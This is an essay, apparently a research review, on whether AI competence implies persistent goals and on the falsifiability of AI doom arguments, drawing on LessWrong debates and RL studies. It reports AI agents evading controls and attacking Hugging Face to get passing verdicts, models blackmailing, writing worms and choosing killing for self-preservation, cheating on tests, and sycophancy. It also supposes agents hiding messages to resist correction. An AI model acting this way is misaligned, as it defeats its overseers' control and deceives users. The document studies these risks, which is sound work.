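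The agent is clearly competent at means-end reasoning, and it showed tenacity in dealing with the missing supplier and the telephone orders. Its behaviour is strong evidence that it has no persistent goal of selling things, since an agent with that goal would have done the second job badly or tried to avoid it.

An agent that raises sales one month and lowers them the next, as its owner instructs, might still have some other persistent goal. The two instructions are opposites, so anything the agent does under both needs a further explanation. If it copied the owner's passwords in both months, it may have done so because they were useful for both tasks, which would be ordinary instrumental convergence. To check, the owner could give it a job for which the passwords are useless, such as translating a recipe. If the agent still copied them, it would be pursuing something that neither sales instruction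 explains.

Christiano's own prediction suggests another candidate. An agent that wants a good score would do both jobs well, because the owner judges it on the sales figures each time. Obedience to opposite instructions therefore rules out a goal about sales but not a goal about scores. To test for the latter, the owner could leave the figures open to editing and see whether the agent edits them upward in the first month and downward in the second. A commenter in the Soares thread proposed looking for an AI that reliably trades on its own behalf instead of as a proxy for a person or a company. The shop's agent would show this if it asked a supplier for computing time for itself in return for a large order.

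The owner could test for defence against correction by announcing the change of instruction a week early. An agent that merely follows instructions would keep selling until the week was over. One that defended its goal might hide the message or sign customers up to year-long subscriptions that the owner could not cancel. This could happen even if the goal came from a prompt. An agent told to maximise this year's sales can predict that a new instruction in July will reduce them. If it acts to prevent the change, it is no longer merely following instructions.

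Some goal can be found to fit any behaviour, so describing the agent as having had one goal all along, to do whatever the current instruction said, tells us little about it. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* counts something as a goal only if it helps to predict what an agent will do in new circumstances, which excludes "goals" such as choosing actions that start with the letter A. The post acknowledges that it has no theoretical way to draw this line. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* adds that a system that can be described afterwards as maximising something does not necessarily work by maximising it.

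### Do the replies get from competence to danger?

Kokotajlo answered that wanting is a matter of degree. He thought language models in 2023 did want things to some extent, at least after the right training and inside a program such as AutoGPT, which ran a model in a loop towards a stated goal. He took Soares to mean only that these models wanted things to a much lesser degree than people or future AIs. That reading explains the opening of Soares's post, which had puzzled Christiano.

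It does not establish the bold claim, because a system can become more tenacious without developing goals of its own. A better satellite navigation system recovers faster from each wrong turn, but it doesn't start choosing its own destination. Another commenter tried to fill this gap by arguing that an AI able to handle real-world obstacles robustly could also handle the controls that people place on it. The AI plausibly could, but whether it does depends on whether it treats the controls as obstacles or as part of the job.

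In July 2026 hundreds of agents treated them as obstacles, so tenacity can be dangerous even if the goal ends with the task. In a different discussion, on *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, a commenter argued that if an AI puts superhuman effort into a goal incompatible with human survival, it is no comfort that it would have had another goal in another context. Someone replied that being extremely good at research may require goal-directed thinking, but not the habit of optimising the whole universe towards one goal. The reply seems right that competence alone does not imply this habit. An argument from tenacity to catastrophe also requires a premise about how far the agent will go before it stops.

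Kokotajlo also thought the definition of wanting should not require that people be unable to control what an AI wants. He preferred to establish first that success at long tasks goes with wanting, and then to argue about whether people will be able to see and control what AIs want. He has a point about the word, since an employee who works hard on whatever the manager assigns does want to finish it. But this reply gives Christiano what he needed, because success at long tasks is then not evidence that people will be unable to control AIs, and the argument for danger has to support that premise some other way.

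Christiano answered that it would be better to point out that language-model agents already pursue goals, and that more competent ones would be frightening if they wanted something that conflicted with what people want. Kokotajlo said this was almost exactly the pitch he had been giving. By the end, the two disagreed mainly about whether Soares had meant the same thing.

Another defender accused the critics of changing the subject. The critics were asking whether an AI can do X without wanting Y, when the original question was whether it can do X without wanting anything. Soares would nearly always say that it can do X without wanting Y in particular. The defender added that an AI good enough at answering hard and varied questions would probably have goals, and that answering questions was unlikely to be the main one. This repeats the bold claim, and the defender gives no more argument for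 it than Soares did.

The most substantial reply in the thread was a commenter's quotation of Soares's 2022 argument against complete plans, made under Raemon's post. Soares argued that even in chess, nobody can write down at the start which moves to play, so the program has to keep running as the game unfolds. This gives a reason why long tasks require something that keeps steering.

The critics accepted that something has to keep directing the work toward a goal, but did not think it had to be a model with a long-term goal of its own. Someone could ask a model at each step which action would do most for a given goal. One critic described a six-month project in which a person reviews each hour of the AI's work and rates how good it looks for the final objective. At 40 hours a week, that would be about a thousand ratings. The AI would learn to do what the rater approves of, and the people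 would still be the ones who cared about the six-month result.

The critic said companies work somewhat like this. A defender objected that employees do want things, because managers give them strong reasons to please their superiors. The critic agreed but doubted that employees need to want the long-run result, and thought how dangerous a want is depends heavily on its time span.

So Soares's reply shows that the whole arrangement of people, software and model must be tenacious, without showing that the model has a persistent goal. It is stronger as a point about cost. Hourly ratings will miss some of the best routes to a distant result, and a company that relies on them may lose to one that lets the AI find its own way. Another commenter, setting out the opposing case, described how this could become dangerous. As problems get harder, developers let the system clear more of its own obstacles,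 until the whole is dangerous even though the network inside never had goals about the world. (The same commenter thought that strong forces worked against this outcome.)

### Would a changeable goal stay changeable?

Jeremy Gillen argues in *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform* that goals set by a prompt tend to turn into persistent ones. The thread contains no argument for this. Gillen, who co-wrote *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, once thought that language models with a little extra training could be useful superhuman helpers without being dangerous. He changed his mind because he came to believe that an AI can overcome new obstacles only if it chooses actions for their results.

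A questioner asked Gillen to distinguish between a system that works towards one fixed goal in all contexts and one that can work towards different goals depending on the context. The questioner thought that high capability implied only the second kind, and that the first was much more obviously dangerous. Gillen mostly agreed about what capability implies, but argued that the second kind is unstable. A person who drops everything to chase ice cream does worse at other things, will notice this, and will try to correct it. A person who ignores free money on Tuesdays will be annoyed about it on Wednesday. Gillen argued that competent research needs some long-term goals, and that these create an incentive to merge or remove whatever conflicts with them.

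This is the best argument that competence leads to a persistent goal, and it depends on memory. The Wednesday person is annoyed because they remember Tuesday and bear the loss. A model that starts each conversation afresh has no record of the others, so it loses nothing by maximising sales for one customer and minimising them for another. The incentive is more plausible within a single long project, or for an agent that keeps notes for months. Gillen thinks that training also creates some pressure, because the same network learns from every task. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* predicts that training will push the other way, since a lasting goal of the model's own would compete with whatever earns reward on the current task. Gillen says that the strength of the incentive varies by case, and that he does not know how hard such inconsistencies are to remove.

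Capable models might also notice the conflict by thinking about themselves. A commenter on *LLM AGI may reason about its goals* expects this to happen eventually, and compares doubting it to assuming that an employee will never think beyond the task in front of them. But a model that reflects has to judge its goals by something it already cares about. If it cares about doing what its users ask, reflection could just as well make it more willing to change tasks.

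*Two Tales of AI Takeover* considers a shorter argument, that an agent with a goal about the future will protect that goal because keeping it makes success more likely. The essay accepts that this gives the agent some reason to resist change, but argues that other things the agent values may outweigh it. This is Thorstad's point about robbing banks, applied to an agent's own goals. Gillen's argument and this one both identify a pressure towards persistent goals, but neither shows that the pressure is strong enough to produce them by default.

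### What reasoning models change

The o1 flag episode does not answer Christiano's objection, because he wrote in 2023 that no one disputed that a language model could propose methods that respond to obstacles. o1-preview did this when it got around a broken test machine. The episode is evidence of greater competence and tenacity, since the setting was more realistic and nobody pointed out the obstacle.

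Reasoning models could more directly undermine a version of the objection made by Ryan Greenblatt, later one of the Hugging Face investigators. He argued that the language-model agents of 2023 posed no risk from hidden goals, because people wrote their prompts and surrounding software, understood why these worked, and could read the agents' intermediate goals in their chains of thought. He added that this would change if developers did a lot of reinforcement learning and most of the agents' power came from it, rather than from imitating people or from human engineering. Another commenter thought developers were quite likely to do this because the gains would be so tempting.

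Reasoning models such as R1-Zero partly meet Greenblatt's condition, because most of R1-Zero's final AIME score came from reinforcement learning. Rewarding a model for its final answers is also very different from having a person rate each hour of its work.

The July 2026 agents are a better test of Christiano's claim that people can control a model's goals by changing the prompt. These agents pursued a goal that their instructions had not set. However, ChatGPT's ordinary software and standing instructions made such behaviour far rarer in OpenAI's later test. People therefore still had a great deal of control over these models, but they could not count on an agent to pursue exactly the goal in its prompt.

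The agents pursued a passing verdict, which is close to Christiano's 2023 prediction that models would seek reward or something correlated with it. It also fits Soares's vaguer expectation of a tangle of goals. A model that sought a good score under every prompt would have a persistent goal that people could not remove by giving it a different task. The shop owner's test with editable sales figures would be one way to look for such a goal.

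## The charge that no observation could count against the argument

Proponents can answer Christiano by saying that present models are too weak to have the persistent goals that would make an AI dangerous. Critics object that proponents could say the same about any model that behaves well. The argument would then be unfalsifiable because it would be compatible with every possible observation, and a model like o1 could not confirm it either.

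### Predicting the end but not the path

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, made this complaint on LessWrong in 2024, in reply to an announcement of MIRI's communications strategy. He thought several people at MIRI put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century above 80% unless the world paused AI development, whereas his own estimate was below 20%. He wrote that MIRI's researchers rarely offer novel predictions about what will happen before the catastrophe, which makes their theories "appear unfalsifiable". He argued that anyone who understands AI well enough to be so confident of a catastrophe should be able to make a checkable prediction about the years before it. He knew of no major MIRI prediction in 20 years that evidence had confirmed.

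According to Barnett, Yudkowsky's answer is that endpoints are easier to predict than the points in between. Barnett called this a cop-out, and commenters gave examples for both sides. In support of Yudkowsky's answer, nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it survives an hour is about one in a billion billion. Similarly, people who cannot predict any of Stockfish's moves still know that it will beat them. In support of Barnett's objection, an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can predict where in the sky it will appear before impact, even without knowing its colour.

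The atom and Stockfish are predictable because physicists have measured many half-lives and Stockfish has won many games. Barnett made a similar point about chemical reactions, whose end states chemists can predict from well-tested theory. Nobody has that kind of record with superintelligence. Barnett also asked what the chess match corresponds to in the real world, and whether the AI even wants to win. The consequentialism argument is meant to answer that last question, so a proponent who relies on the Stockfish analogy has assumed the answer.

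Yudkowsky's reply is a good reason for MIRI not to predict dates and incidents. But the commenter who brought up the asteroid asked only for predictions specific to the theory, and some defenders have made one or two. For example, Soares claimed in 2023 that success at long tasks correlates with wanting things.

Another commenter argued from probability theory that MIRI's views must have been falsifiable all along. If its researchers became more confident over the years, they must have observed something that was more likely if they were right, and the opposite observation would have made them less confident. One person replied that people also change their minds by reasoning, as mathematicians do when they prove a theorem. Someone else said he had been persuaded mostly by the poor quality of other people's arguments and plans for alignment. He therefore predicted that researchers would continue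 to lack a clear theory of alignment. That prediction could turn out false, but no experiment on a reasoning model would test it.

### The Mechanize essay

Barnett returned to the subject in November 2025 in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), written with his co-founders at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. The three were answering critics who say the company's work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the outcome. They chose *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as the closest thing to a standard statement of the critics' case.

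The essay is about the book's wider theory that training gives AIs preferences very different from those of humans, and that powerful AIs will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. It does not discuss the word "consequentialism" or whether hard problems require search. If Barnett and colleagues are right, they have undermined the claim that an AI will have the wrong goals, but an AI could still need search to solve hard problems and could still work around every obstacle.

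The critics ask for a theory of deep learning that makes testable predictions about earlier systems, not for an existing unfriendly superintelligence as proof. Without such predictions, they say, the theory in Yudkowsky and Soares's book is "functionally unfalsifiable". In the chapter with the main argument for misalignment, they count roughly 800 words of dialogue between two fictional aliens, more than 1,400 words about an invented AI company, and effectively no empirical research. They also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares neither anticipated today's language models nor predicted that such capable models would be easy to make friendly, and that when the evidence came in, the two "consistently argued that their theories were always compatible" with it.

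The word "consistently" is too strong, because in 2021 Yudkowsky told Ngo that GPT-3's abilities were some evidence for Amodei's outlook and that so much progress without self-improvement had surprised him. But these concessions do not seem to have changed his conclusion. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the book, observes that Yudkowsky's pessimism has stayed stable since 2022 while much else in AI has changed.

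Barnett and colleagues are also inconsistent in charging that the theory is unfalsifiable. They write that the theory "would most naturally predict" AIs plotting to kill everyone, yet millions of people use AIs every day, often in situations that were not in the training data, and rarely catch one doing so. If the theory predicts plots, their absence counts against it, so it is falsifiable. The charge makes more sense against the version that Yudkowsky and Soares fall back on when someone points out the missing plots.

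In that version, friendly behaviour is weak evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers trained language models to imitate people and to be friendly chatbots that would sell, so a model's insistence that it is friendly reveals little about its internal state. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a co-worker who brings in homemade cookies. The co-worker could be planning to poison the office, but nobody would take that idea seriously without specific evidence.

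The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because people have long experience of co-workers with cookies and know that almost none are poisoners. S.K., a LessWrong user who answered the essay line by line, adds that no known AI could take over or survive without people, so a model that destroyed humanity would gain nothing by it. If so, both sides should expect to see no plots against humanity. But weakness does not explain the absence of smaller offences, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were also too weak to take over the world.

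### Alien drives or human drives

In the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares do cite incidents involving real models. They list six kinds of evidence for "alien drives":

- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed, schemed, wrote worms (programs that copy themselves between computers) and left itself messages.
- Several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves, in a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic had constructed.
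- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, became wildly antisemitic and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update.
- Chatbots drove users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

They say the list looks just like what their theory predicts, and not like what we would see if it were easy to make AIs nice. Barnett and colleagues answer that every item is distinctly human, noting that Hitler was a real person, and they think a "human drives" theory fits all six better. They add that such behaviour is rare in AIs, as it is in people.

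The critics' alternative is at least as hard to refute as the theory they criticise. People have lied, cheated, flattered, killed and joined cults, so almost anything bad that a model does after training on human writing will resemble something a person once did. To test the two theories against each other, someone would have to say beforehand what a non-human drive would look like.

S.K. proposes, after the fact, an example of an alien drive that people struggle to explain. OpenAI's GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals and got users to post messages about it on Reddit, and S.K. sees the same obsession in two Claude models. This is a better candidate for an alien drive than antisemitism, though someone who thinks the models' drives are human could point to human mystics. Reward for undetected cheating would explain the cheating on coding tasks without any need to call the drive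 behind it human or alien.

The list is also less relevant to the consequentialism argument than to the theory of alien drives. Blackmail, killing for self-preservation and cheating on tests are at least ways to achieve a goal. Grok's antisemitism and ChatGPT's flattery are bad, but they need not involve choosing actions by their predicted results. S.K. blames the Grok episode on a system prompt that told the model not to shy away from well-substantiated politically incorrect claims. If that is right, an ordinary instruction had an effect its writer did not intend, which raises a concern about control whether or not Grok was pursuing a goal.

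Some published replies no longer rely on AIs being alien. S.K. suggests that if AIs did have human drives, aligning them might be no easier than preventing the Germans from endorsing Nazism. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Barnett and colleagues, one commenter called the alien preferences a red herring, because a single superintelligent human with selfish preferences would also be very dangerous. That may well be true, but if human drives are dangerous enough, the six incidents can be worrying without being alien, and they no longer confirm a prediction that AIs would be alien.

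Others on the forum objected to the demand for empirical evidence. One argued that the relevant behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, so if a person can think of a strategy for deceiving the training process, that is reason enough to worry about later models, even if present models cannot carry it out. The same commenter complained that when researchers demonstrate such behaviour, people dismiss the experiment as a toy. An argument can be good without having made any predictions, but this one has premises about what training does to neural networks, and logic alone cannot establish those.

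A critic on LessWrong was pretty sure that Yudkowsky and Soares would not have changed their minds if none of the six incidents had happened. He is probably right, because they reached their conclusion long before the incidents. The incidents can still count as evidence for someone undecided, provided that they were less likely under the rival theory.

How much observations of present models count as evidence depends on how suddenly AIs become dangerous. The book discounts such evidence mainly because of a gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone, and "after", when it could. Safety methods tested before the gap have to work on the first try after it. Barnett and colleagues reply that there is a large continuum between powerlessness and world domination. Microsoft is somewhere in the middle, since it would be hard to shut down but cannot wipe out humanity. Barnett and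 colleagues expect AIs to pass through that range too, where people can observe problems and correct them. Kraus likewise finds that Yudkowsky and Soares do not make clear why they expect such a clean break, and concludes that their thesis is unproven but that it is "far too early for skeptics to declare victory". Well-behaved AIs of middling power would be real evidence against the theory if the transition is gradual, but if it is sudden, there might never be any to observe.

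### Asking for a commitment

Two years before the Mechanize essay, readers of Soares's 2023 post *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* tried to get him to make predictions. In the comments, Christiano asked Soares which tasks require wanting, and then at what point he would change his mind.

Another commenter answered with Soares's reply to a similar request. Soares did not expect the next generation of models, if trained only on data up to 1990, to come up with good ideas about what a superintelligent machine should do. One idea that would count is Yudkowsky's proposal that the machine should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought about it longer. The commenter proposed a more general test, which is to remove all discussion of some deep insight from the training data and see whether the model can rediscover it.

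This is a specific task, although a developer would have to train a large model from scratch to try it. But it tests for original thinking, whereas Christiano had asked how ability is connected to wanting. If a model passed, Soares would have been wrong about how soon models would think of such things, but the result wouldn't test his claim about wanting unless somebody had also measured whether the model wanted anything.

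Another commenter in the thread made dated forecasts and invited Soares to do the same. The commenter gave a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025 AIs could write novels that won at least half their comparisons with a random novel from a typical American bookstore. The judges would be either people who did not know which novel was which or language models that agreed with human judges at least 70% of the time on similar tasks. If that happened, the commenter gave an 85% chance that AIs "basically as tool-like as GPT-4" could do it. Together, these forecasts imply about a 60% chance (0.70 × 0.85) that a tool-like AI could write such a novel by the deadline. Writing a novel is close to one of Soares's own examples of long tasks, so a clear success would have counted against him.

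The deadline has passed, but neither forecast can be scored with any confidence. Nobody appears to have published a contest on those terms, with whole novels and a random choice from a bookstore. The first forecast was about what AIs would be able to do, so the lack of a contest does not make it false. The second applies only if the first came true, and scoring it also requires a way of telling how tool-like a system is. The forecaster admitted not knowing how to define this in a way Soares would accept.

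One commenter replied that defining "tool-like" is almost the whole disagreement, and that researchers are many scientific insights away from being able to do it. The commenter compared the problem to asking what separates living from non-living matter. The forecaster answered that Soares must have based his conclusion that GPT models did not want much on something he observed, so people could settle a bet by their own judgement and leave unclear cases unresolved, or ask a number of AI researchers how much a system seemed to want things. The forecaster's argument is stronger, because Soares began his post by observing that models did not seem to want things, which he could not have done if no one could tell.

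The same forecaster expected most real-world agency to come from surrounding software that prompts a model to plan, criticise and revise, rather than from the model itself. Reasoning models count somewhat against this forecast, because R1 learned to criticise and revise its work without such software. OpenAI's later test of rule-breaking under ChatGPT's ordinary software counts in the forecast's favour. The forecaster also predicted that by the deadline there would be a new defence of the views of MIRI's circle, and that a range of people would still not have changed their minds. This was a very safe prediction, since long disputes generally produce new arguments and leave some people unconvinced.

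Bets would make both sides more careful. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a participant in the discussion of Barnett and colleagues offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines to advanced AI, or against what such timelines supposedly imply. Someone who bets that everyone will die can't collect if they are right, so the two sides would have to bet on something earlier that they disagree about.

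### Unfalsifiable compared with what?

Kokotajlo, who defended Soares in that thread, thinks the critics misuse the concept of falsifiability. He describes his views as similar to MIRI's but less extreme, and Barnett exempted him from the complaint because he has made detailed predictions. After discussing the complaint with Barnett in person, Kokotajlo wrote that falsifiability is a relation between two theories. A theory is unfalsifiable only relative to a rival that makes the same predictions, and the rival is then equally unfalsifiable relative to it. He thinks the critics should say that MIRI's theory and their own predict the same things until it is basically too late. He considers this unfortunate for everyone, but not a reason to think MIRI is wrong.

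In another discussion he used the cartoon of a dog sitting in a burning room. People who say that the fire will grow and kill the dog are making a testable prediction against anyone who expects the fire to go out. But if someone agrees that the fire will grow and thinks the dog will survive, the disagreement can't be tested until the end. Similarly, he argued, those who warned of AI catastrophe made a risky prediction relative to people who thought AGI was impossible in their lifetimes or expected AI to be a tool instead of an agent, but not relative to people who expected agents without a catastrophe.

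Kokotajlo still thinks the charge is useful against people, though not against theories. Fortune-tellers and pundits, for example, take care to avoid predictions that differ from what their audience already expects. He thought MIRI did better than the average intellectual in this respect but was not the best, and guessed that he and Barnett both had more concrete forecasting records than Yudkowsky.

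Martin Randall, another commenter, objected that falsifiability is not symmetric. If one theory says that the sky is green, a second that it is not green, and a third that it could be either, looking at the sky will refute one of the first two, but nothing could refute the third. Similarly, if Jesus came again tomorrow, that would refute those who deny he will return, but if he didn't, the believers would not be refuted. Kokotajlo answered that believers must assign some probability to his arriving tomorrow, so each day without an arrival is slight evidence against their belief.

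Kokotajlo's answer works if the believers commit to a rate. If they give each day a chance of one in 10,000, then 10,000 uneventful days, or about 27 years, shift the odds against them by a factor of about 2.7. If they say only that the event will happen when the world is ready, no amount of waiting counts against their claim. The claim that an AI will defend its own goals once it is capable enough has the same problem as long as nobody says how capable.

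Evidence can favour a more specific theory over a vague one that nothing can refute. If the third theory gives green and not-green a probability of 0.5 each, and the sky turns out to be blue, the evidence favours the second theory over it by two to one. A theory that allows for every outcome has to spread its probability across them, so it gains little when any one of them happens. This supports Randall's asymmetry, but it also supports Kokotajlo's view that evidence favours one theory over another and never counts for a theory in isolation.

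Randall extracted predictions from a 2007 MIRI blog post about the power of intelligence, including that an AI can earn money, be charismatic and prove the Riemann hypothesis. He thought the predictions had aged very well, but an uncharismatic Claude in 2025 would not have refuted the claim that an AI *can* be charismatic.

As Kokotajlo saw it, MIRI had said that AGI was coming and would kill everyone, and other people had denied both claims. He was frustrated that these people now accepted the first claim but called the second unfalsifiable. MIRI deserves credit for the first claim, but that credit does not extend to the second. Another commenter pointed out that physicists were right that the Higgs boson existed, but many were wrong about supersymmetry, which they had expected to explain its mass.

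### What skilled search is evidence for

A worked example shows how proponents and critics can disagree about o1 without either side making a mistake in reasoning. Suppose there are three views about language models, and that the observation is skilled search, meaning search good enough to solve hard problems. The probabilities here are illustrative, not estimates:

- If persistent goals emerge in capable models, the probability of seeing skilled search is 0.9.
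- If goals stay prompt-set, it is also 0.9, because a model needs search to do well at whatever its user asks.
- If language models cannot plan, it is 0.05.

The strength of the evidence for one view over another is the ratio of these probabilities. Skilled search favours persistent goals over the view that models cannot plan by 0.9 ÷ 0.05, or 18 to 1. Between persistent goals and prompt-set goals, the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.9, or 1 to 1, so skilled search favours neither.

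The effect on someone's beliefs also depends on what they believed before. In the table, one reader initially considers the three views equally likely, and the other already favours prompt-set goals.

| View | Undecided reader, before | After | Critical reader, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent goals emerge | 33.3% | 48.6% | 10% | 10.5% |
| Goals stay prompt-set | 33.3% | 48.6% | 85% | 89.2% |
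| Language models cannot plan | 33.3% | 2.7% | 5% | 0.3% |

The undecided reader can truthfully report that skilled search made persistent goals much more probable, but it raised the probability of prompt-set goals exactly as much. The critical reader can reasonably change their estimates very little, because they never gave much credence to the view that the evidence ruled out.

Proponents who say that o1 confirmed the argument seem to have the third view in mind, or the related view that language models would remain passive tools. Some people did hold such views, including those Soares was answering in 2023, but Christiano did not. Yudkowsky was closer to the third view in 2021, when he attributed GPT-3's abilities to memorised shallow patterns. He did not say that language models would never plan, but he was among those surprised.

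Critics compare persistent goals with the second view. Barnett and colleagues hold a form of it in which AIs sometimes misbehave in familiar ways and developers patch the problems over successive versions. They name sycophancy and reward hacking among the most plausible future risks. The six incidents count against the rival view that Yudkowsky and Soares name, which is that it is easy to make AIs nice, but they count much less against the view of someone who already expected such incidents.

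Researchers can separate the first two views with an observation that is more likely under one than the other. Suppose they test whether a model pursues the same goal under unrelated prompts. The chance of finding such a goal might be 0.5 if persistent goals emerge, and 0.05 if goals are still set by the prompt. Finding one would then favour persistent goals by 10 to 1, while finding none would favour goals set by the prompt by 1.9 to 1 (0.95 ÷ 0.5).

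A proponent may reply that present models are too weak for the test to find much. If that lowers the first probability to 0.05 as well, neither passing nor failing the test is evidence about persistent goals any longer. Proponents therefore cannot treat misbehaviour as confirmation and good behaviour as meaningless. They can, however, consistently treat misbehaviour as the stronger evidence. If the probabilities were 0.1 and 0.01, finding a persistent goal would count 10 to 1 in favour, while finding none would count only 1.1 to 1 against. Twenty independent tests that found nothing would together count nearly 7 to 1 against.

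The same rule applies to METR's concern that a future model with very few faults might be hiding them. This concern is a good reason to give a clean record less weight as evidence of safety. But a clean record would be evidence of danger only if a dangerous model were more likely than a safe one to produce it.

The July 2026 agents pursued a passing verdict, which counts against the view that goals always come from the prompt. Their behaviour is much weaker evidence for persistent goals, since a rewarded habit would also make it likely.

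The figure of 18 to 1 also assumes that reasoning models really search. Someone who thinks they mostly reproduce patterns of reasoning from their training data would say a model that can't plan could still produce convincing chains of thought. If the probability of that were 0.45 instead of 0.05, the same transcripts would favour persistent goals over the third view by only 2 to 1.

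## Whether the models' ability comes from search or from imitation

Anyone who says o1 vindicated the consequentialism argument assumes that reinforcement learning put search into the model. Some people who are very afraid of consequentialist AI doubt this. One is Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies "brain-like" AI, future systems that would learn much as brains do. He expects a superintelligence to be ruthless by default and to kill everyone, but he thinks today's language models get almost all their ability from imitating people.

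### Two explanations of ability

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Byrnes (2026) starts from the fact that random actions almost never achieve anything impressive. If an AI founds a company and runs it for years, something must explain how it found the right actions. He thinks only two explanations work in practice. One is consequentialism, in which the AI has goals for the future and searches for actions that achieve them, as reinforcement-learning agents and planning programs do. The other is imitation, in which developers train the AI to predict what a skilled person would do, and the AI then does it.

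When a commenter asked how he knew there were only two, Byrnes added conventional programming, which he doesn't think leads to superintelligence. He gave a reasonable but inconclusive argument that if another plausible approach existed, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it.

In *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025), he puts the share of a language model's skilled behaviour that comes from imitation at 99%. He illustrates this with admittedly made-up chances that a model will write a correct proof of something difficult:

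- 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training;
- 0.1% after pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict human text;
- 1% after training on human or AI preferences;
- 30% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

Byrnes counts in bits, where each bit is a doubling of the probability of success. Pretraining supplies about 156 doublings and the later stages together about 8, so on these figures imitation accounts for 95% of the doublings. The result depends heavily on the starting point. If the comparison began with a model that writes proof-like nonsense and is right once in a million attempts, pretraining would supply only about 10 doublings, compared with 8 from the later stages. Someone who needs a proof would also care a lot about the rise from 1% to 30%, even though it takes few doublings.

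Byrnes concludes that reinforcement learning mostly favours some of a model's existing patterns over others, rather than building new ones. He allows that this might change if companies scale it up enough. A commenter on the 2026 post objected that reinforcement learning's share of training was already growing, so older papers might soon be out of date. Another asked whether Byrnes would change his mind if models were still not ruthless once reinforcement learning dominated their training. Byrnes answered that this would bear on his view only if reinforcement learning had made the effects of pretraining irrelevant, and that using more computing power on it than on pretraining would not be enough.

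### What 256 attempts show

Among the papers Byrnes cites is one that tests the claim directly. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems that its base model, the version before this training, could not. They used a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

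pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has probability p = 0.02 of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 2% with one attempt and about 99% with 256. If p is zero, that chance stays at zero however many times the model tries.

Training can therefore raise a model's score with one attempt per problem and lower its score with many. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves each with probability 0.02. Training raises the probability to 0.9 on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other. The average score with one attempt rises from 2% to 45%, but the expected share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts falls from 99% to 50%.

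Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 competition mathematics problems and kept 821 others for testing. The table shows the percentage it solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | Unseen problems, 1 attempt | Unseen problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
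| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The model learned to solve many problems on the first attempt that it had previously solved only occasionally, but the range of problems it could solve at all shrank slightly. After step 150, it improved much more on its training problems than on unseen ones.

The same pattern appeared in larger models, and in programming and visual problems. On the 2024 AIME, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In one set of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model never solved.

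Yue and colleagues write that base models overtake trained ones on every benchmark as the number of attempts increases, but their figures include exceptions. On MATH500, an easier test, the base model solved 96.2% of problems within 256 attempts. Models trained with each of six reinforcement-learning algorithms scored slightly higher, though longer training with one of them lowered the score below the base model's. These differences amount to only a few problems, so they aren't evidence that training widens or narrows the range of problems a model can solve.

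A model that tries hundreds of times may reach the right number by luck rather than sound reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought that had reached the right answer on the hardest problems. On the AIME, they found that the base model had produced at least one correctly reasoned chain for five of the six problems they could judge.

One of the base model's chains published as correct works out how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The model first gets a negative number of people, rejects it as impossible and starts again. It then reaches another contradiction, writes that it will try a different approach and gets 73, which is right. But its final working contains two errors that cancel out. It adds the four groups to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The method is sound, so the answer isn't a pure guess, but it is generous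 to call the reasoning correct. The chain also shows a model checking its work and backtracking before any reinforcement learning.

By contrast, Yue and colleagues found that a model of similar size trained to imitate R1's chains of thought beat its base model however many attempts the two were given. This supports Byrnes's view that imitation can supply abilities that reinforcement learning does not. But R1 itself got much of its skill from reinforcement learning, so the result does not show where the abilities first came from.

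### Can reinforcement learning go further?

Yue and colleagues studied models of up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) that answered each problem in a single response. They suggest that agents acting over many turns might learn something new, and they leave open whether models given much more training would eventually surpass the base model. Byrnes is unsure how far to trust their numbers.

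Later work disputes that the limit applies to reinforcement learning in general. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) agrees that the standard method tends to stay within the base model's range, because a model learns nothing from problems it never solves, but holds that a curriculum can overcome this limit.

A curriculum generally means choosing or ordering problems so that some prepare the model for others. For example, if a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a batch of 16 attempts has a 0.16% chance of containing a success to learn from. If the model first practices on easier problems and its success rate rises to 5%, that chance becomes 56%.

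According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, a model's range has grown if it can solve previously unsolved problems within the same large number of attempts. This is a sensible practical test, but it cannot distinguish a new ability from one that was already present but very rare. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts will fail 256 attempts in a row about 97% of the time, so a tester would probably record the problem as beyond it. The distinction may not matter much for the consequentialism argument, since an ability that training makes 500 times more common can be dangerous even if it was present before training.

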